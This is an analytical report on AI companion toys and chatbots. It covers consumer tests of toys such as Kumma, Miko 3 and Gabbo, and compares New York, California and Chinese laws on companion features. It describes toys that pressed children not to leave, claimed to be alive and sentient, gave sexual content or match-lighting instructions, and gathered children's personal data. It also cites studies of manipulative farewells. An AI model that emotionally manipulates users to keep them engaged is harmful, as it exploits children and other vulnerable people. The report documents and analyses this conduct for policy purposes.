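The toys on sale combine the features that these experiments tried to separate. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on several of them. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* lists Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear; Grok (not the chatbot), a $99 plush rocket for children aged 3 to 12; and Miko 3, a $189 wheeled robot for children aged 5 to 10.

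Two of the toys PIRG tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go, according to PIRG's report, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* reports that some toys expressed sadness when a child tried to stop playing. PIRG published further tests in December. Particle News' *Expanded tests find AI toys deliver sexual content, dangerous instructions* reports that Grok became clingy to hold children's attention. Miko 3 told testers that it was "alive" and "sentient", shivered, and pressed them to take it along.

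Companion apps for adults make similar pleas when users say goodbye. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, "I need you" delayed adults less than any other tactic, but a four-year-old may find a shivering toy harder to refuse. The finding that emotional requests for help make children feel closer to a robot is consistent with this. The product tests don't show whether it is true, because they recorded the toys' behaviour but not how long children stayed. They also don't report how often the toys pleaded at goodbye, so "at times" could mean most goodbyes or only a few.

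Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3, a plush alien called Grem and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu. Education Week's article on the tests, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), says such toys may remember past conversations, ask children about their daily lives and tell them that they "love" them. Some of the toys are also advertised as companions that are always available.

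The company behind a toy may store much more than the toy mentions in conversation. Teresa Murray, a co-author of PIRG's report, told NPR that the toys may collect children's voices, names, dates of birth, likes and dislikes, and the names of their favourite friends (Michigan Public, 2025). Miko's maker warns customers that it may share some data (The National, 2025).

In the museum study, a robot that asked about a child's age and favourite sport gained trust, and the trust scale included whether the robot could keep a secret. This finding is more worrying for internet-connected toys, which can ask similar questions and gain similar trust while sending the answers to a company.

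Much of the publicity was about unsuitable content. Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and sometimes discussed sex explicitly in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. Common Sense Media judged 27 per cent of the outputs in its tests unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. The share may be lower in ordinary use, because testers deliberately try to elicit unsuitable content and most small children don't. But if a toy's safeguards weaken over a long conversation, discouraging a child from leaving also makes unsuitable content more likely.

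The companies have mostly responded to concerns about content. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models in November 2025, and Particle News reports that Kumma returned to the market after a brief audit. FoloToy told PIRG that it relies on its own filters. Alilo, whose talking rabbit had explained sexual practices to testers, said it was conducting a review. Blocking talk of matches and sex would not necessarily stop a toy from acting sad at bedtime.

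Changing one toy also does little to make the next one safer. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* covers a PIRG report from March 2026, which found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT. PIRG's researchers also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, with little vetting. Google prohibits the use of its Gemini models in products for under-18s, but Miko robots and a soft toy called BubblePal use them.

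### Miko 3 and an ordinary bear

Miko 3 isn't cuddly, but both PIRG and Common Sense Media tested it. The table compares it with a bear that has no electronics.

| Feature | Ordinary bear | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | None | Replies to what the child says |
| Memory | None, apart from stains and wear | May recall past conversations |
| Personalisation | Only in the child's imagination | Possible, using what the child has told it |
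| Initiative | None | May ask about the child's day; urged users to take it along |
| Claims of personhood | Only those the child invents | Shivered; said it was "alive" and "sentient" |

The entries for memory and personalisation are the least certain, because Education Week describes the tested toys as a group. Also, a toy that can recall a conversation may rarely do so.

A girl who decides her toy bear is sad can decide it has cheered up when supper is ready. But if the robot Miko 3 says it is sad, she has to argue with it or walk away.

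### Young children with Gabbo

Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched young children play with a talking toy. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published the first report of the project, AI in the Early Years, in March 2026. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the project as the first systematic study of how such toys may influence development up to the age of five. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, the team observed children with a cuddly toy called Gabbo, ran an online survey and held focus groups with early years educators. Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* gives the children's ages as 3 to 5.

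Gabbo is an AI toy made by Curio, which also sells Grok and Grem. Dezeen (2026) reports that the toy repeatedly blocked social and pretend play or failed to respond properly to children's emotions. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo replied with a formal reminder about guidelines that ended, "Let me know how you would like to proceed." When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", according to DESIblitz, it answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going," and then asked what to talk about next.

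The second reply combines several features badly. Gabbo calls itself a bot, says it is happy, and asks a question to keep the conversation going. It responds to the word "sad" but doesn't address the child's sadness. A silent bear wouldn't have answered the child, but it wouldn't have changed the subject either. Goodacre warned that children could be left with neither comfort from the toy nor support from an adult.

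The reply to "I love you" fails in a different way, because a request to follow guidelines sounds mechanical and makes no sense to a five-year-old. A toy can be kind without claiming to love a child. It could say, for instance, that it is a toy and can't love people, but that the child could tell someone at home. *Transparent robots* suggests that such honesty would reduce closeness somewhat, but a five-year-old could understand it.

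These exchanges show how one toy responded to particular children, but not how often it responded badly or whether its replies had any lasting effect. The published accounts also don't mention a comparison group that played with a silent Gabbo. That matters because even an ordinary toy can interrupt pretend play if two children want it, and a sad child may ignore any toy. The observations are most useful for showing how the toy's responses to small children differed from what was intended.

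### What a talking toy might add or displace

The best case for these toys is that they may help children with language. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre that Gibson co-directs, says the study found that talking toys could support children's language and communication, despite their faults. A toy that answers lets a child practise taking turns and making herself understood, which a teddy bear can't do. Children also learned better with Ahmad's adaptive robot, which is encouraging, but they were at least 10 and were using a robot built for a lesson.

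A bond can also be useful. Van Straten and colleagues cite an argument by Pearson and Borenstein that a robot must form some bond with a child to promote the child's welfare effectively. Ligthart and colleagues had in mind repeated treatments and tutoring, which give little help to a child who loses interest after two visits. In those settings, making a robot harder to abandon may be a benefit, provided an adult decides when the sessions end.

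Critics fear that the toys will displace things children need more. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports an advisory in which child advocates said that young children are especially susceptible to false trust and friendship, and need contact with other people and time to play with all their senses. The most specific concern is about pretend play, which the Cambridge researchers saw Gabbo block. A child who pours imaginary tea for a stuffed bear decides everything that happens in the game, but she loses that control when a toy says it doesn't understand or starts a quiz.

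Whether a talking toy displaces something valuable depends on what the child would otherwise be doing. Half an hour with one could be better than half an hour of videos but a poor substitute for a bedtime conversation with a parent. Makers often present the toys as alternatives to screens, but Common Sense Media found that some direct children to apps, videos and subscription content.

The robot experiments are a poor guide to heavy use. The children in Ligthart's study spent about 75 minutes with Hero in total. Common Sense Media reports that some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, which is 24 times as long. It also warns that a subscription ties a child's attachment to a monthly payment. If the parents stop paying, the toy could stop talking while the child still has it, which cannot happen with a blanket.

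Most of the children in the experiments were between 7 and 10, but some talking toys are for children as young as 3. Van Straten and colleagues note that children get better at telling what is real, especially in the media, at about 8 or 9. Younger children may believe a toy's claims more readily, or they may pay less attention to its words than to how soft it is.

Most of the possible benefits don't depend on the features that worry people. To practise language, a child needs a toy that answers and perhaps asks questions, but not one that says it is alive or acts upset when she leaves. She would lose very little if the toy said goodnight when she did, but a company that sells subscriptions would find that design harder to choose.

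## Laws that single out companion features

In 2026 New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys for children while a task force studies how the toys affect development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. For chatbots, lawmakers there and elsewhere have instead listed specific features. Each list implies a hypothesis about which features do harm, and experiments can test it.

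### New York's definition of a companion

New York's first law on the subject took effect on 5 November 2025 and applies only to an "AI companion". The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines this as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship in three ways. It retains information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalise the interaction and encourage further use. It asks unprompted questions about emotions. It keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The word "and" joins the three, so a product has to do all of them. The definition excludes customer service bots, systems for a business's internal use, and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

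Suppose a man talks to an app about his divorce every night for a year. The app stores details such as the date of the hearing, but it asks how he feels only when he has raised the subject. However much he relies on it, the app falls outside the definition, because it has memory and an ongoing personal dialogue but doesn't ask unprompted questions. An app that asks about his feelings every evening but keeps nothing from earlier conversations also falls outside it.

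A company can therefore avoid the law by removing one feature, though the law requires little. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* lists the main duties: detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are talking to an AI.

New York's definition of a companion requires all three features, which implies that the danger lies in their combination. In the invented experiment with talking bears, memory and initiative did little harm separately and a lot together, but nobody has run a real version. The closest evidence is Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which casts doubt on the definition. Warmth increased attachment in that trial and memory added little, yet a warm chatbot without a memory would not count as a companion in New York.

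### From "and" to "or"

New York's second law, S9051B, drops this approach. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes almost every chatbot and probably a talking toy. The law lists twelve "unsafe" features, any one of which makes it unlawful to offer the chatbot to a minor. This kind of rule covers many more designs. Three features can be present or absent in eight combinations, and a rule that requires all three covers one of them, while a rule that requires any one covers seven.

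Under the law, a chatbot used by a minor may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions. It may not claim a personal or professional relationship with the minor, or authority over them. It may not present personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter. It may not ask unprompted questions about the minor's emotions, or use personal matters that the minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The law also bars sexual material, deceiving minors about the chatbot's nature, encouraging self-harm, drug abuse, secrecy or isolation, and optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety measures. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

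The rule on personal matters is stricter than a twelve-hour limit. If a girl mentions at breakfast that her parents are separating and then ends the session, the chatbot can't use this in a new session that evening, although only ten hours have passed. The twelve-hour limit matters only in sessions that last longer than that. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the text of the rule restricts only using the information, not storing it. The rule also covers only information "acquired from the user", so a profile typed in by a parent would apparently be exempt.

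The law also affects adults. A company may offer the restricted features only after confirming through an approved method that the user is not a minor, and it can't accept a user's word that they are 18. It must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. An adult who refuses every check gets the version for minors.

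The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured users sue. Lawmakers removed both provisions but tightened the rule on flattery. The January text banned flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, while the final text bans it outright.

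Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June as the effective date, which Bot Mutiny could not reconcile with the law's text. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted one violation for each of 1,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $25 million.

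No lawsuit against this law appears to have been filed by early December 2026, but the trade group NetChoice is challenging related New York rules. It sued on 13 November over a law that requires warning messages on websites (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It is also trying to block the state's rules on personalised feeds and overnight alerts for children, which are due to start on 25 January (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

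### California's reminders and time limits

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot mostly by what it can do for a user. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this definition, unlike the one in New York's 2025 law, doesn't mention retaining a user's history or starting unprompted exchanges. Both apps in the divorce example could therefore count as companions in California.

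SB 243 restricts almost no companion features. The company must say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. It must also have a protocol for suicidal users. When it knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a suggestion to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual material. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable times. The final law omits that provision, which would have been the most direct attempt to limit habit formation.

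In September 2026, California added SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law" after a 16-year-old who died by suicide after interacting with ChatGPT. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law requires risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, it limits a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day.

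A time limit only restricts how long a child uses a companion, so it doesn't help a child who depends on one but uses it for just a few minutes a night. The rule against encouraging emotional reliance addresses dependence more directly, and it lets companies decide which features to change.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether that meant only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text, translated in full into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), is narrower. It covers only services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide *continuing* emotional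 interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and education are exempt unless they also provide such interaction.

Several duties match features that researchers have studied. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must prominently remind them that an AI is generating the replies. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the interaction to keep them there. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Users can copy or delete their chat histories, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those chats.

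The measures use both tests for manipulation from the discussion of training. One article concerns intent and forbids providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. Another concerns effects and forbids pandering to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. The second could apply to a chatbot that learned to flatter from its users' ratings, even if nobody wanted it to. But a regulator would have to show that the flattery caused the dependence and that relationships suffered, and no experiment has yet demonstrated that whole sequence.

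Fines in serious cases run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if a breach endangers life or health and causes harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The power to shut a service down is probably a greater threat to a large company.

### What the evidence supports

The table compares the restricted features with the closest evidence for each.

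| Restricted feature | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Implying humanity or feelings (New York) | Attachment rose in a month-long trial, but warmth and humour changed too | Moderate for attachment, weak for dependence |
| Claiming a relationship (New York; partners and relatives in China) | Interviews with companion users | Weak, because no trial varied it alone |
| Flattery (New York; in China if it causes dependence) | Agreeable advice made adults surer they were right | Strong for judgment, weak for dependence |
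| Unprompted emotional questions (New York) | Interviews; a robot's ordinary questions raised children's trust | Weak |
| Using personal matters from earlier sessions (New York) | Two trials found little effect on adults; a small one found some on schoolchildren | Weak, and the effect on adults looks small |
| Obstructing exit (China) | Manipulative farewells kept adults talking a little longer | Strong for delay, none for dependence |

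The evidence for restricting these features is weak for different reasons. Hardly anyone has tested claimed relationships or unprompted emotional questions, so a ban on them might turn out to be well aimed. Researchers have tested memory, and it had little effect on attachment in adults. Legislators can fairly reply that adult volunteers are a poor guide to lonely 14-year-olds, and that they can't wait ten years for trials on children. That justifies acting on weak evidence, but it doesn't help them choose which features to restrict.

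New York's list also does not fully cover some features with better evidence behind them. In the farewell experiments, hinting at one more thing was the most effective way to delay people who were leaving. That hint makes no obvious emotional appeal and claims no relationship, so it may be lawful in New York, though China's rule on leaving would probably cover it. Chai's experiment showed that choosing replies by predicted engagement brings people back more often. New York forbids optimising engagement only when it overrides safety measures, so a company could still choose harmless replies because they are likely to keep a child talking.

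The law could produce useful evidence if researchers follow teenagers in New York and in a state without such restrictions. But all twelve restrictions start together, so if dependence fell, researchers could not tell which ones had worked.

### Where ordinary conversation ends

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether her essay is any good, the reply "Your opening is strong" could count as a personal opinion, and also as flattery if the opening is only average. A chatbot that plays a waiter to help her practise French is suggesting that it is a human character. The exemption for research and technical help doesn't cover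 either case if the chatbot can discuss anything else, as general assistants can.

Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* raised a similar worry about SB 243, whose definition might include website chatbots and virtual assistants. But narrow definitions also have drawbacks, as the divorce app shows. People also find companionship in general assistants that aren't sold as companions, as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants had. So a broad scope seems right to me, and the problem is the vague list of features. The attorney general could fix much of it with regulations that give examples, starting with role-play for schoolwork.

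### Free speech

Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* describes S9051B as a "design-based" bill. That label matters because American courts generally give governments more room to regulate products than speech. But the bill defines nine of the twelve features by the chatbot's outputs, including opinions, so a company could argue that the state is censoring content under the label of design.

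In its existing cases, NetChoice claims that the rules on feeds violate the First Amendment, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*. It also challenges warning messages, arguing that a state can't make websites deliver the state's messages. That argument would apply more naturally to California's reminders than to New York's bans.

Defenders of the law can answer that when a product falsely tells a child it is alive, the claim resembles deceptive advertising more than an opinion. That answer is convincing for claims of personhood but much less so for a ban on all opinions, since a chatbot can call a novel dull without deceiving anyone. The rule on memory should be easier to defend than the ban on opinions because it restricts what a company does with information. If courts ask for proof of harm, however, little evidence would support the memory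 rule.

### Losing a useful memory

Under New York's rule, if a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he is allergic to nuts, the chatbot can't use that information when he asks for a biscuit recipe on Thursday. Nor can it use a girl's mention of suicidal thoughts when she asks about painkillers the next day, even though the earlier conversation could reveal the danger. The rule has no safety exception. It leaves the 2025 law's crisis duties in place but is unclear on whether a company may use an old conversation to meet them.

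There are good reasons to limit memory even if it doesn't deepen attachment. Stored notes can make a model more likely to repeat a user's mistakes, and children disclose things that a company should not use. But these are accuracy and privacy problems, which need different rules. China lets users delete their histories, which addresses some of the privacy problem without requiring the chatbot to forget an allergy. New York could keep its ban on using personal matters to prolong a conversation and permit uses that protect the child or that the child has asked for.

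### Lonely users

Companions comfort some people, and the law's supporters accept this. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of SB 1119 by California's Assembly Committee on Judiciary, says they can offer support and comfort before listing the harms. A teenager with nobody else to talk to might lose more from New York's law than one with plenty of friends.

In the trials, adults who used warm chatbots for a month ended up in no better emotional or social health than those who used cold ones, so most people may lose little if chatbots are made less like friends. A chatbot in New York can still respond kindly when a child says he is sad, because the law restricts only emotional questions and content that go beyond a direct response. But the trials did not include children, and a few users may benefit a lot from a warm chatbot.

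Changing a companion's personality may hurt people who are already attached to it. Teenagers on Reddit described grief when an update did this. The New York law could cause many such changes at once, and it has no transition period for children who already have a companion. China's measures require providers to warn users before closing a service, or to announce the closure promptly if they can't warn them in advance. A similar rule for personality changes that a law forces would cost companies very little.

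China also dropped a ban on services that simulate relatives for elderly users, which had been in the draft described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final measures encourage companionship for the elderly but require providers to explain the risks. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures' standard for vulnerability is too simple and should take mental state into account. An 80-year-old widow who sees her family often may need less protection than an isolated man of 30, but neither China's special protections nor New York's list covers him. Identifying him would require the company to monitor his state of mind, using the kind of information about health and feelings that New York doesn't want chatbots to use with children.
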